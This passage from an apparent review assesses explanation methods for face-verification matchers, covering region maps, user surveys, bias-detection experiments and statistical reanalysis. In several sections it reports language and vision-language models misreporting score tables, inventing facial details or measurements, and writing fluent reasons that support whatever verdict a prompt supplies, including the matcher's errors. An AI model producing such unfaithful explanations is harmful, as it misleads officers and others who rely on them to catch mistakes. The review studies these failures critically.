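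An average over a whole collection can also hide faults in the maps that matter most to an officer. If a matcher errs on one pair in a thousand, the maps for those errors could all be wrong without noticeably changing the average. Researchers planning a user study should therefore run the test on the pairs that participants will see, and report the results for the matcher's errors separately.

A further weakness of all these tests is that they check maps by hiding parts of faces, which is also how the methods make the maps. If a matcher reacts to the black patch itself, and not just to the loss of what it covers, the same error affects both the map and the test.

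Cut-and-paste tests avoid some of this by making a known change. *Found in Translation* starts with two photographs of the same person and alters one, for example by adding a fake mouth or half of another person's face. The maps responded to the changes, but they also marked some unaltered areas as dissimilar. The paper attributes this to the network responding to the face as a whole, so that a new mouth can change the effect of the cheeks. That is plausible, since the matcher combines the whole face into one vector. But a faulty map would produce the same stray marks, and a few altered photographs cannot separate the two explanations.

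*Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) introduced a large benchmark based on known changes, called the "inpainting game". Software repainted one feature of a person's face, such as the nose or the eyebrows, to create a doppelganger that a particular face network would match less well. The benchmark has 3,648 puzzles made from photographs of 95 people. Each puzzle contains a new photograph of the person, an original reference photograph and the repainted version. The explanation method has to mark the pixels in the new photograph that fit the original better than the doppelganger. Only the repainted feature differs between the original and the doppelganger, so only marks inside that area are correct.

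The benchmark includes a doppelganger because the area around the eyes and nose dominates almost every comparison of two faces. A map of a single pair therefore tends to look much the same whoever is in the photographs, and with the doppelganger the method must identify something more specific.

Unlike the hiding tests, this test has a known answer, but the problem is artificial. Williford and colleagues themselves note that real lookalikes rarely differ in only one compact feature. Lu and colleagues object that a matcher judges two images at a time, not three, and that building such a collection takes thousands of edited images. A network may also react to traces of the repainting, so a map could mark the right place without showing that the new nose mattered.

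### Putting region scores into words

A text explanation can come from a language model given a table of region scores, a vision-language model given the two photographs, or a model trained to explain face verification. Only the table contains measurements of how the matcher's score responds to each part of the face, and the language model can still misreport them.

In *Found in Translation*, three small language models received the similarity score of a pair, given as 64%, and a table of ten facial areas. The area below the right eye was the most dissimilar, at −0.0041, and the right side of the nose was the most similar, at 0.0010. The models did not see the photographs. They only had to report which areas had a plus and which a minus, and all three got some of them wrong:

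- CodeLlama listed the eyes, the forehead and the right cheek as differences, then described the same areas as similarities and the nose as a difference. It added an invented comparison with two photographs of somebody's grandmother.
- Zephyr described the middle of the forehead as similar, although its value was negative.
- Beagle named five areas and got three of them the wrong way round. Its text was also the one that the largest share of survey participants preferred.

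When the researchers removed some of the guidance from the prompt, CodeLlama generated text about the distance between the eyes, which was not in the table.

These models were far weaker than today's, and a current one would probably copy ten signs correctly. So would a fixed template with gaps for the area names, which needs no language model. But neither would fix the deeper mismatch between the table and the question. The model was asked why the similarity was 64%, but the table's values add up to nowhere near 64%. The negative values total 0.0112 and the positive ones 0.0017, so the table mostly lists reasons why the score was not higher. A model that has to explain a high score from those numbers is more likely to give a reason that is not in the table.

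Prose also does not show how much the values differ. The value for the right eye was 39 times that for the right cheek, yet Zephyr's text lists both as areas that "show dissimilarities".

### A model trained to explain verification

Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *VerLM*, built a model that writes about two faces directly from their vectors. A face network produces a vector for each photograph, and further layers compare the vectors and convert them into a form that GPT-2, an early language model, can use to write the text. The model and the matcher both work from face vectors, but the wording does not come from the matcher.

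Hannan and colleagues trained VerLM on explanations that a Llama model wrote for 79,771 pairs of faces. The Llama model described each face separately, then combined the two descriptions into a paragraph about similarities and differences. Given the correct answer, it also wrote why the faces did or did not match. The team reports that human annotators later verified the texts. VerLM therefore learned to imitate explanations from a model that had been given the answer and had no access to the vectors.

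Some of the training texts show the effects. One, for two photographs of the same woman, includes the phrase "the minor difference lies in the level of detail regarding facial hair", which is a difference between the two written descriptions rather than the faces. VerLM's own output can be just as odd. For one pair, it listed dark brown hair and a defined jawline for both people, then cited differences in hair colour, facial structure and skin tone as suggesting two different people.

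The evaluation could not detect such faults because it measured only how closely VerLM's wording resembled Llama's, and a text that turns "similar" into "different" can still resemble the reference closely. VerLM scored 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of similar meaning, but a version without its comparison layers scored 0.89. Hannan and colleagues leave tests of faithfulness and usefulness to future work, and *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* also notes that they present no analysis of invented details.

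### Models that look at the photographs

A vision-language model that receives the two photographs makes its own comparison. Supplying the matcher's score tells it the result but not the reason.

*MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, March 2026) tested how reliable such descriptions are. It used 10,000 pairs, half of them match pairs, from IJB-S, a difficult collection with surveillance images and extreme head angles. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the pairs and explained their judgments, with different amounts of help from face matchers. Both models could also answer "uncertain", which lowered their share of correct answers because every pair was either a match or a mismatch.

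| Who judged the pairs | Match pairs correct | Mismatch pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with similarity scores | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o with scores and decisions | 75.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with scores and decisions | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| A commercial matcher alone | 99.69% | 100% |

GPT-4o failed to recognise a quarter of the match pairs even when given the matchers' decisions. An officer using this set-up would sometimes see the matcher's "match" decision above a paragraph supporting a different conclusion.

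Correct answers did not guarantee sound explanations. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a side view of a face with a front view. Its explanation listed similar noses, matching ears and a broad forehead, which nobody could properly compare at those angles. It also included a statement that the side view made the nose and lips harder to see. Sony and colleagues conclude that the explanations often contain facial details that the images do not support or that a reader cannot verify, and that adding a matcher's scores and decisions does not reliably fix this. They illustrate the problem with examples but do not count how often it occurs.

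What they did measure is a likelihood ratio, a figure that forensic scientists use to express how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. In this case the evidence is the explanation itself:

1. GPT-4o received 13,200 pairs from a separate collection, along with the correct answers, and wrote an explanation for each.
2. A program turned each explanation into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A standard compression step then shortened the list.
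3. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the explanations of match pairs and another to those of mismatch pairs.
4. For a new explanation, written without the correct answer, they calculated how probable its numbers were under each model.

likelihood ratio = probability under the match model / probability under the mismatch model

explanation score = likelihood ratio / (1 + likelihood ratio)

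If a new text is four times as probable under the match model as under the other model, the ratio is 4 and the explanation score is 0.8. A text that is equally probable under both models gets 0.5.

The ratio measures how strongly a text resembles the ones GPT-4o writes about match pairs, not whether the ears it describes are visible in the photograph. The explanations also include the verdict, so a high score may depend heavily on the word "match". Sony and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is only a stand-in for reliability and that a text with invented details can still score well.

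The likelihood ratios separated match from mismatch pairs better when the prompt included both scores and decisions, but scores alone did not bring the same benefit. On all five measures of the distance between the two groups of texts, GPT-4o's texts were less distinct with six matchers' scores than with no scores. They were most distinct when GPT-4o was given the correct answer, as one would expect if the model fits its reasons to whatever verdict it receives.

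### Prompts that already contain the answer

The same three researchers were more favourable a year earlier. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's explanations pointed to meaningful facial features and fitted well with how people analyse faces. The study also gives the clearest evidence that the wording of a prompt can determine the explanation.

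The team chose 200 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection, with 50 pairs for each of the four possible outcomes from a matcher named AdaFace. They gave GPT-4o each pair with three different prompts. The leading prompt gave AdaFace's score and decision and asked why the photographs showed the same person (or, after a rejection, different people). Another gave the score, attributed it to "a face recognition model" and asked for an explanation. The neutral prompt gave no score and asked whether the photographs showed the same person.

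| AdaFace's result | Leading prompt | Score only | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False non-match | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| False match | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| All pairs | 116 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

These figures count correct decisions about identity, although the paper labels them as the accuracy of the explanations. Nobody scored the facial details in the texts one by one.

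With the leading prompt, GPT-4o agreed with 84 of AdaFace's 100 errors and gave reasons for doing so. For one false match, its answer to the leading prompt cited the alignment of the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. Its answer to the neutral prompt cited differences in the jawline, brow shape, nose width and eye spacing. GPT-4o had therefore used the eye spacing in the same photographs as evidence both for and against a match.

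This fault would be easy to overlook in ordinary use because, when a matcher is nearly always right, a leading prompt nearly always produces a correct conclusion. An officer most needs a warning when the matcher is wrong, but in those cases the prompt produces a fluent explanation that supports the error.

Explanations can misuse numbers in the same way. Grok-4, another vision-language model, examined a pair that AdaFace had wrongly accepted with a score of 0.2374. It correctly judged that the photographs showed two people, but cited the "low" score as support, although it was high enough for AdaFace to accept the pair. Its text also gave a nasal index of 0.6 to 0.7 and a distance between the eyes of 30 to 35% of the width of the face. A lay reader cannot tell whether the model measured these figures or made them up.

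The neutral prompt omits the matcher's score and decision, so GPT-4o's response is a second opinion rather than an explanation of the matcher's result. An officer may find that useful, perhaps more useful than an explanation, but presenting it on screen as the matcher's reasoning would mislead her.

GPT-4o's perfect result with the neutral prompt also calls for some caution. Some of AdaFace's errors came from badly cropped photographs or a failure to find the right face, and a model given the wider picture can avoid these errors without being better at comparing faces. The photographs are public, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o was correct on 74.5% of 4,000 IJB-S pairs that the team chose because they were hard for AdaFace, or 78.8% excluding the 221 pairs it declined to judge.

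The 2025 and 2026 studies are consistent if decisions and explanations are considered separately. GPT-4o could judge clear photographs well and describe them in terms that a person would find sensible, but neither study shows that its explanations reflect how the matcher reached its decisions. Newer models may detect more detail and invent less, but that would not give them access to the matcher's computation.

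### Real similarities between different people

An explanation can avoid invented details and still support the wrong conclusion. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, from August 2026, includes several such cases. In one, the vision-language model Gemma gave photographs of two different people a similarity score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. The researchers judged this text to be specific and well grounded in the photographs.

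In another false match, all four models the study tested gave high scores. The explanation from one of them, Ovis, listed similar eyebrows, eyes, noses and mouths, and consistent jaws and cheekbones. Many pairs of strangers share such features. Suppose a description like "similar oval face, straight nose" is true of 60% of match pairs and 30% of mismatch pairs. It is then twice as likely to be true of a match pair, so an officer who started at even odds should move only to two to one. Features that tend to occur together provide less evidence than the same number of independent features, so a list of five can seem like stronger evidence than it is.

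The study's researchers read a small set of difficult cases themselves, checking whether each text referred to visible features, named specific ones, compared the two faces, expressed suitable doubt and avoided invented details. These are sensible standards for describing photographs, but a text could meet all five without mentioning anything that affected a separate matcher's score.

The study also allows a rough test of how much information the texts carry. A third model combined the scores of two others and, in the best combination, reached an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) of 1.17%. When it also received their written reasons, the best figure was 1.22%. With the photographs and the scores it reached 1.08%, and with the reasons added, 1.06%. The written reasons therefore added almost nothing to the scores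 for deciding who was in the pictures, though a human reader might use them differently.

Text explanations helped when they exposed a mistake that a reader could check by eye. Two models rejected a pair of photographs of the same person, and InternVL's text gave the reason that one face was male and the other female. The first photograph also showed a second person, who had probably misled the models. An officer who read that explanation could look at the photograph and see what had gone wrong, which a score alone would not have shown.

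Claims about the matcher need a different check. If a text attributes a match to the jaw, a researcher can cover the jaw in both photographs and see whether the score falls. If the score stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong, unless another feature made up for the loss of the jaw. A claim such as "the overall structure is consistent" doesn't name a feature to cover, so this test can't show that it's wrong, but that gives an officer no more reason to believe it.

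## What users say they prefer

The easiest way to learn how readers react to explanations is to show them several and ask which they prefer. Covering the jaw in both photographs can show whether a sentence about the jaw is true of the matcher, but not how readers react to that sentence.

In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) assumed that people attend to particular parts of a face, such as the eyes and nose, so a region map of named parts should suit them better than a map of single pixels. They collected no user feedback on that version. *Found in Translation*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, showed 61 people the revised maps and text explanations from three language models. Few surveys have shown lay people both maps and text for face verification.

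### Who answered

The survey was an online form, open for one week. The team advertised it on one author's public Instagram account, which had over 1,000 followers, and on r/SampleSize, a Reddit group of 222,000 people who volunteer to answer surveys. They also advertised it through the mailing lists of university laboratories that work on AI, law and social studies.

This was a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. Of the 61 respondents, 72% were aged 25 to 34, 55% had a master's degree, and one person (2%) was 65 or over.

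The team classed 41% of respondents as technical because they worked in technology or engineering, and the rest as non-technical. Some of the non-technical group may have known a lot about AI, since the mailing lists reached people in laboratories that study its legal and social effects. Of all respondents, 32% described themselves as very knowledgeable about AI or as experts, and only 15% said they knew nothing about it.

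The paper acknowledges a possible "bubble" effect, because some respondents resembled the authors in age and background. People who follow a researcher on Instagram may also want the research to succeed. A larger sample of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of what people like these think, but it would not solve either problem.

Recruitment bias affects some answers more than others. A table that is too small to read on a phone is probably too small for phone users everywhere, but the share of people who like a certain map could be quite different among border officers or retired bank customers.

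### More detail can look like more accuracy

Respondents first compared three ways of dividing the face. The simplest had 13 broad areas and counted both eyes as one area. The second also had 13 areas but separated left from right, and the most detailed had 30. Half of the respondents preferred the 30-area version.

In the paper, 61% of the non-technical group chose the most detailed version, compared with 35% of the technical group. One non-technical respondent explained, "It contains more details, making it seem more accurate." These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion that technical users appreciate detail and non-technical users favour simplicity.

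That comment describes a real risk, because a designer could divide each cheek into ten pieces and colour them at random, and the map would look more precise without containing more information. The respondents had no way to check the colours, so they could judge only how precise the map looked. When they gave reasons for choosing the 30-area version, 69% mentioned precision and 63% completeness, but only 19% mentioned clarity. These percentages fit a group of just 16 comments, so the 19% represents three people.

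Preferences probably also depend on the setting. Someone filling in a form at home has time to study 30 coloured areas, while an officer with a queue of travellers may want only three.

### Clear, satisfying and still puzzling

The respondents also rated the explanations and the table of scores that came with the map:

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Found the explanations clear | 76% | 74% |
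| Were fairly or very satisfied | about 86% | 59% |
| Found the score table useful | 95% | 74% |

The two groups gave similar answers about clarity, but the non-technical respondents, who are closer to the intended audience, were less satisfied and found the table less useful. About 6% of them said the table's values were unclear.

One of these critics wrote that the area under the right eye was very dissimilar and the right side of the nose similar, "but I cannot understand how you got the 64% value." The respondent had read the table correctly and noticed the gap described earlier, that the listed values do not add up to the pair's score of 64%. The paper instead treats the comment as a difficulty in understanding the table. On a rating scale, this person would count as confused, and someone who never wondered about the 64% would count as satisfied.

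### Choosing between three texts

Each respondent also chose a favourite among the texts by Beagle, CodeLlama and Zephyr. Beagle's text was the most popular, chosen by 43% of the technical group and 44% of the non-technical group. About a third of each group chose CodeLlama's and just under a quarter chose Zephyr's.

This order does not match how accurately the texts reported the table. Zephyr's text was the least popular, although it misreported only one of the nine areas it named, while Beagle's misreported three of five. The comment about the 64% shows that the form included the same table, so respondents could have noticed these mistakes, but nobody asked them to check for any.

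According to the paper, respondents liked Beagle's text for its organisation and its references to the coloured map. The text usefully explained what the two colours meant, but a printed legend can do this without a language model and without the risk of misdescribing the nose.

The paper also suggests that CodeLlama's example about two photographs of somebody's grandmother makes the explanation easier for non-technical readers. The survey does not support this, because the text was about equally popular in both groups. Nobody tested whether the example helped readers understand the pair of images they were shown.

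Every group chose between texts, so the result only compares three writing styles. A reader might prefer Beagle's style and still have understood the map just as well, or better, without any text. To test whether the text helped, the team would have needed to show some respondents only the map and table, then ask everyone a question with a right answer, such as which area counted most against a match.

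### Region map against heatmap

In the survey's best-known result, 78% of respondents preferred the region map to a heatmap made with LIME, a widely used explanation method. The preference was shared by 90% of the technical group and 71% of the non-technical group. LIME divides an image into "superpixels", small patches of neighbouring pixels that need not follow the outline of a nose or an eye. The survey form briefly explained the patches and colours.

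It is hard to say what they preferred about it, because the two pictures differed in several ways at once:

| | Region map | LIME heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Units | named facial parts | superpixels |
| Colours | orange and purple | red and blue |
| What the colours mean | similar or dissimilar | more or less important |

A respondent may have liked the named parts or just preferred orange to red. The region map also gave more information for comparing two faces, because it distinguished similarities from differences. Drawing the same scores in the same colours, once on superpixels and once on facial parts, would have shown whether the parts themselves affected what respondents preferred.

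The names of the two options may also have affected respondents' preferences. Their comments refer to the "semantic" and the "traditional" approach, which suggests the form used these labels. "Traditional" could make the heatmap sound outdated, although one person preferred it partly because it was traditional. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Visual Explainability*, advise researchers to keep participants unaware of the study's goal. They also call "Which is better?" a subjective question because one person may want a cleaner picture and another a more specific one. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would have been an easy improvement.

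Several people liked the region map because it matched how they compare faces themselves. One wrote that "it's closer to the way I reason when comparing two faces". This is evidence that the map is plausible, but the matcher may not compare faces the way the respondent does. One supporter of the heatmap did not want an easier explanation "if it's less accurate as to what it's actually doing". The vote could not show which map was more accurate, and no one had to use either map to decide whether two photographs showed the same person.

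### Checking the arithmetic

Some of the published percentages do not fit together. The following recalculation does not appear in the paper.

The technical group's 90.48% matches 19 out of 21 people, and the non-technical group's 70.59% matches 24 out of 34. The clarity ratings also fit groups of these sizes. The two groups total 55 people, whereas 41% and 59% of 61 respondents would be 25 and 36. Six people may have skipped these questions, but the paper does not mention this.

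| Preferred | Technical | Non-technical | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region map | 19 of 21 (90%) | 24 of 34 (71%) | 43 of 55 (78%) |
| LIME heatmap | 2 of 21 (10%) | 10 of 34 (29%) | 12 of 55 (22%) |

The paper reports that 12% preferred the heatmap, but 12 looks like the number of people, which would be 22%. It also gives the technical group's share as 2.40%, when 2 out of 21 is about 9.5%. Going by the published totals, users preferred the region map by more than six to one, but the real ratio was less than four to one.

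The figures for the simplest division of the face have a similar problem. The paper reports that 26% of all respondents preferred it, but also reports 26% for the technical group and 11% for the non-technical group. The overall figure should lie between the two group figures, at about 17% given the stated group sizes.

None of this changes the main result. Even if all six missing people had preferred the heatmap, the region map would have won by 43 to 18. This sample was not random, but in a random sample of 55, a result of 78% would be compatible with a true figure of roughly 66% to 87%. The gap between the two groups is less certain, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

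### Other surveys of face explanations

*Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability* (Bousnina, Ascenso and colleagues, 2024) presents a more formal way to collect such judgments. Participants compared maps from two tools, FV-RISE and the CorrRISE method described earlier. The researchers repeated some comparisons, either unchanged or with the two maps swapped, to identify participants who answered carelessly. *Found in Translation* reports no such check. Checking for careless answers makes the preferences more reliable, but a person can still consistently prefer an inaccurate map.

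Preferences also depend on experience. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, surveyed 101 people, of whom 48.5% worked with deep learning, so this was not a sample of lay users. The task was also different, because the models estimated gender, age or expression from a single face. Participants answered eight questions by picking the explanation or explanations that helped them most. They could choose between:

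- a saliency map
- feature inversion, which reconstructs a picture from the network's internal representation of the face
- feature visualization, which produces pictures of the patterns that parts of the network respond to.

Most people preferred saliency maps, but those who had used or built explanation tools did not. People who had implemented both deep learning and explanation methods preferred feature visualization. John and colleagues suggest that developers benefit from seeing inside the model, while saliency maps give other people an overall picture that is easier to understand. A team that tests an explanation meant for customers on its own engineers could therefore choose the wrong format.

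One of their questions was which explanation "best helps you see why this person has an angry expression". This wording presupposes that the person is angry, so someone who thought the model had made a mistake had no good way to say so. An explanation that made a wrong answer look convincing could have received the most votes.

In *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), the same three researchers had already used a survey whose questions had right answers. They took 24 photographs and hid the areas that each of four map methods had marked as important, which gave 96 images. 154 people judged whether each face was male or female, or happy or sad. A map scored better when people got more answers wrong, because the hidden areas were the ones they needed to see.

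This gives a firmer result than asking which map looks best, but it measures how well the marked areas match the ones people use, and a network may rely on something else. Each photograph also appeared in four versions, so a participant might have recognised a face from a version that showed more of it.

*Interpreting vision and language generative models with semantic visual priors* describes a way to avoid that last problem, in a study of systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers divided both the images and the participants into two groups. Everyone saw all 40 images, but each person saw a given image with only one of the two types of map. Participants rated each map they saw for detail, completeness and satisfaction. A survey on face verification could use the same design, so that a preference for one type of map would not depend on seeing the other beside it.

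### Finding faults before an experiment

A preference survey can save a research team from running an expensive experiment with a bad screen. In *Found in Translation*, one respondent complained that the table was "an image not optimized for smartphones", and another suggested showing the value for an area only when the user clicks on it. The question about the 64% showed that information was missing. The team could fix these problems before asking officers to judge pairs of faces.

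A small sample is often enough to find faults. If a fault affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 respondents will run into it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The respondents should still include older people, phone users and people who know little about AI, because a group of young graduates may never run into the faults that stop others.

Open comments are more useful here than ratings, since a designer can't tell from a low clarity score what to change. Instructions also need testing. The questionnaire in *SketchXplain* (2026), a study of pictures that explain how an AI system reads facial expressions, begins with a happy face beside its saliency map and an explanation that the open mouth was the most important part. A team using a similar introduction for face verification could then ask, "What does purple mean on this map?" A user who answers "the parts that match" has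 the colours reversed, even if she has just rated them as extremely clear.

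## Whether users understand the system better

A user who knows that purple marks dissimilar areas can read the map but may not know how the matcher behaves. Researchers test knowledge of the system's behaviour mainly with two tasks. In a prediction task (the forward simulation described earlier), the user predicts the system's output for a new case. In a fault-detection task, the user studies a system's explanations and decides whether the system has a fault, such as a bias against one group of people.

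Someone can be good at predicting the matcher's decisions but bad at detecting its faults. A passport officer may correctly predict that the matcher will accept two clear, well-lit photos of the same person, but never notice that it does badly with dark-skinned travellers who turn their heads. She needs to predict its decisions so that she knows which pairs to check again. A citizen who has to judge whether a public body should use the matcher at all depends more on detecting its faults.

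### Choosing between a fair and a biased model

The evidence closest to face verification comes from Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*. They trained three face-recognition models, one on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They deliberately left a gap in the training data for the other two. One model's data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and the other's showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, so neither model was trained to recognise the affected group in other poses.

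Forty online participants compared saliency maps made with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. This method works backwards through the network from the model's output, dividing the output at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. Unlike the methods that hide parts of a face, it needs access to the inside of the network.

Each participant completed 32 trials. In each trial, they looked at maps from two of the models, chose between the models and rated their confidence. To choose well, they had to see a difference between the maps and infer from it how the models differed. Suppose both maps show a woman in profile, but one highlights her cheek and eye while the other highlights her hair and the background. A participant might conclude that the second model has never learned to recognise faces in profile.

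| Fair model compared with | Chose the fair model | Chose the biased model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that saw dark-skinned faces only from the front | 52.8% | 47.2% | .36 |
| Model that saw light-skinned faces only from the front | 41.9% | 58.1% | .005 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if every choice were a coin toss. In the first pairing, participants did about as well as chance. In the second, they chose the biased model more often than the fair one. Their confidence differed between conditions but was not systematically related to which model was fair, so nobody could have used it to spot the wrong choices.

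The second result is odd because people should have chosen each model about half the time if the maps had looked alike. A real preference for the biased model would mean that they saw a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, they may have thought that a tidy map centred on the face meant a good model, although the percentages alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Forty people or three hundred choices

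Forty people made 32 comparisons each, for a total of 1,280 choices, but neither percentage can be based on all of them. The number of choices used for each percentage can be estimated from its p-value. With 640 choices per pairing, the p-values would be about .17 and .00005. With 320, or eight per person, they would be about .34 and .004, close to the published .36 and .005. Each percentage is therefore probably based on slightly more than 300 choices, although this number is a recalculation and not a published figure.

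With about 300 choices, 52.8% is compatible with a true figure of roughly 47% to 58%, so the maps may have helped a little in that pairing or not at all.

These p-values come from a binomial test, which assumes that every choice is independent. But one person's choices tend to resemble each other. For example, 33 of the 40 participants might guess while the other seven always pick the map with the most red in the middle. If that habit happens to lead to the biased model every time, the biased model gets about 59% of all choices. The test would treat this result as 300 independent pieces of evidence about people in general, even though the preference came from seven people with the same habit.

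A standard correction reduces the number of choices to allow for this:

effective number of choices = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of choices, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same person. If ρ is 0, every choice is a fresh coin toss. If ρ is 1, each person gives the same answer every time and only the number of people counts. With about 310 choices and eight per person, the result of p = .005 would change as follows:

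| Correlation (ρ) | Effective choices | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | .005 |
| 0.05 | 230 | .016 |
| 0.10 | 182 | .03 |
| 0.15 | 151 | .05 |
| 0.20 | 129 | .07 |

The preference for the biased model would remain statistically significant if each person's answers were weakly correlated, but not if they were moderately correlated. A simple remedy is to give each person one score out of eight and test whether the average of the 40 scores differs from 50%. A statistical model with a separate term for each participant would be more flexible. It may also need a term for each face, because if everyone saw the same few faces, one misleading pair of maps could shift all 40 people's answers in the same direction.

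The correction matters less for the other pairing, where it only widens the range around a result already near chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that these maps did not reliably expose the bias than that they misled people.

### What might expose a bias better

Rodrigues and colleagues tested one kind of map, so a different map, some practice with feedback or a written guide might have led to better choices. The maps may also have contained too little information for anyone to succeed. To find out, researchers could train a simple program to tell the fair model's maps from the biased model's. If the program also failed, the maps would lack the needed information, and training people to read them would not help.

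Bias is a pattern across many faces, so a map of one photograph is poorly suited to finding it. *FaceX* (2024), a paper on classifiers of facial attributes, argues that explanations of individual images make it hard to assess a model's overall behaviour, and proposes summary explanations of the model instead. For the citizen, a table of error rates by skin tone and pose might be even better, because it would show the unequal treatment directly.

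A written guide could also mislead users. Kares and colleagues gave their participants one that used pictures of animals as examples. According to the guide, a map that highlights an animal's distinctive features suggests that the classifier is working well, while a map that highlights unrelated areas suggests that it may be performing poorly. This advice is sensible for a program that has to find an animal in a scene, but a biased face matcher may highlight the eyes and nose of every face. A reader who followed the guide would then conclude that the matcher was working well.

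### Predicting the next answer

Most evidence on prediction comes from related tasks. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) is an early and careful example. Its 64 participants had a technical background, and the system detected objects such as cats and horses in photographs.

In one trial, the participant saw a new photograph and had to predict whether the system would report a horse in it. Twelve similar photographs appeared above it with the system's results. The system had correctly found a horse in six of them, missed one in three and reported a horse that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example, made with the same technique Rodrigues and colleagues later used. The participant listed two or three features she thought the system responded to and two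 or three she thought it ignored, made her prediction and rated her confidence. There were 14 trials, and every correct prediction earned an extra 50 pence.

The new photograph never had a map, so this was the stricter kind of prediction test described earlier.

Alqaraawi and colleagues found that participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the system's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = .045). They calculated one score per person, which avoids treating repeated answers as independent. But the gain was less than one extra photograph out of 14, and the maps made no difference to participants' confidence.

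Someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, higher than either group, because the system reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. The participants could not know this in advance, although the system had also reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples.

Participants were worst at predicting the system's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of the correct detections, but only 47% of the false alarms and 37% of the misses. They expected the system to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only 43% of these photographs. An officer who overestimated a face matcher in the same way would fail to predict its behaviour on the pairs it gets wrong, which are the ones that need her attention.

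The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. With maps, 84% of the features that participants mentioned were ones a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% without. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole picture, such as contrast and brightness, which a map cannot mark because they do not belong to any one spot. Face matchers often make mistakes because of poor lighting and blur, so this limitation could matter more for them than for systems that identify horses.

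### Three rankings of the same maps

If maps help only a little, a developer might hope to find a better type of map by calculation, without the cost of a user study. Kares and colleagues tested that idea on a related task, in the study of technology graduates and an image classifier described earlier. They compared three methods:

- **Grad-CAM** lays a heatmap over the photograph, with warm colours for important areas.
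- **LIME** picks out whole patches of the picture.
- **Guided Backpropagation** produces a grey image that mostly shows the edges of important features.

Each of the 166 graduates saw only one type of map, estimated the classifier's accuracy and predicted its results for 12 classes of object. The researchers also scored the maps with seven mathematical metrics, which measured qualities such as faithfulness to the classifier, simplicity and overlap with the object.

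| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which it was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Trust, like satisfaction, did not differ reliably between the three methods. Users did better with Grad-CAM than with either other method on the accuracy estimates, though on the individual predictions only its lead over LIME was statistically reliable. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics. Before the study, the team had predicted that users would like Guided Backpropagation best and do best with it, but neither prediction was correct.

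Even metrics for the same property ranked explanation methods differently. Grad-CAM did best on a faithfulness test that adds the most important pixels to a blurred picture, but Guided Backpropagation did best by a wide margin on one that removes them.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether maps with better metric scores led to better accuracy estimates within each group. Twelve of the 21 checks showed a reliable link, but in seven of those the better-scoring maps went with worse estimates. Neither a high nor a low score on these metrics is therefore a good reason to skip a user study.

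Those links are uncertain for the same reason as the binomial test. The analysis accounted for repeated answers by the same person, but each group saw maps for only 12 classes of object. One unusually difficult class could affect the results for several metrics at once, no matter how many people took part.

Grad-CAM may also have led for the simpler reason that its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's did not show it at all. All participants could see the original above the map, but the Grad-CAM group did not have to match up two pictures in their heads. Because every group saw maps, the study cannot show whether any of the three methods was better than no map.

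The small gaps between methods are consistent with earlier user studies of saliency maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of those studies, found that features of the explanation had little effect on people's performance, while the accuracy of the AI had a strong one. Benefits were also more common in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. Maps are therefore more likely to help users predict a matcher's behaviour than to help an officer compare two faces, and a good result on prediction does not imply that they help with comparison.

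### When words did better than pictures

Text produced a much clearer improvement in the facial-expression study by Nahulanthran and colleagues. Participants predicted which emotion a model would assign to a face. The 280 lay people, recruited online from four English-speaking countries, were split into seven groups of 40. One group got no explanations, and three each got a common kind of map (LIME, SHAP or a basic saliency map). The last three got explanations based on facial actions, the small muscle movements that make up an expression. One of these groups read a list such as "Inner Brow Raised, Lips Parted, Nose Wrinkled", another saw outlines around the moving parts of the face, and the third got both.

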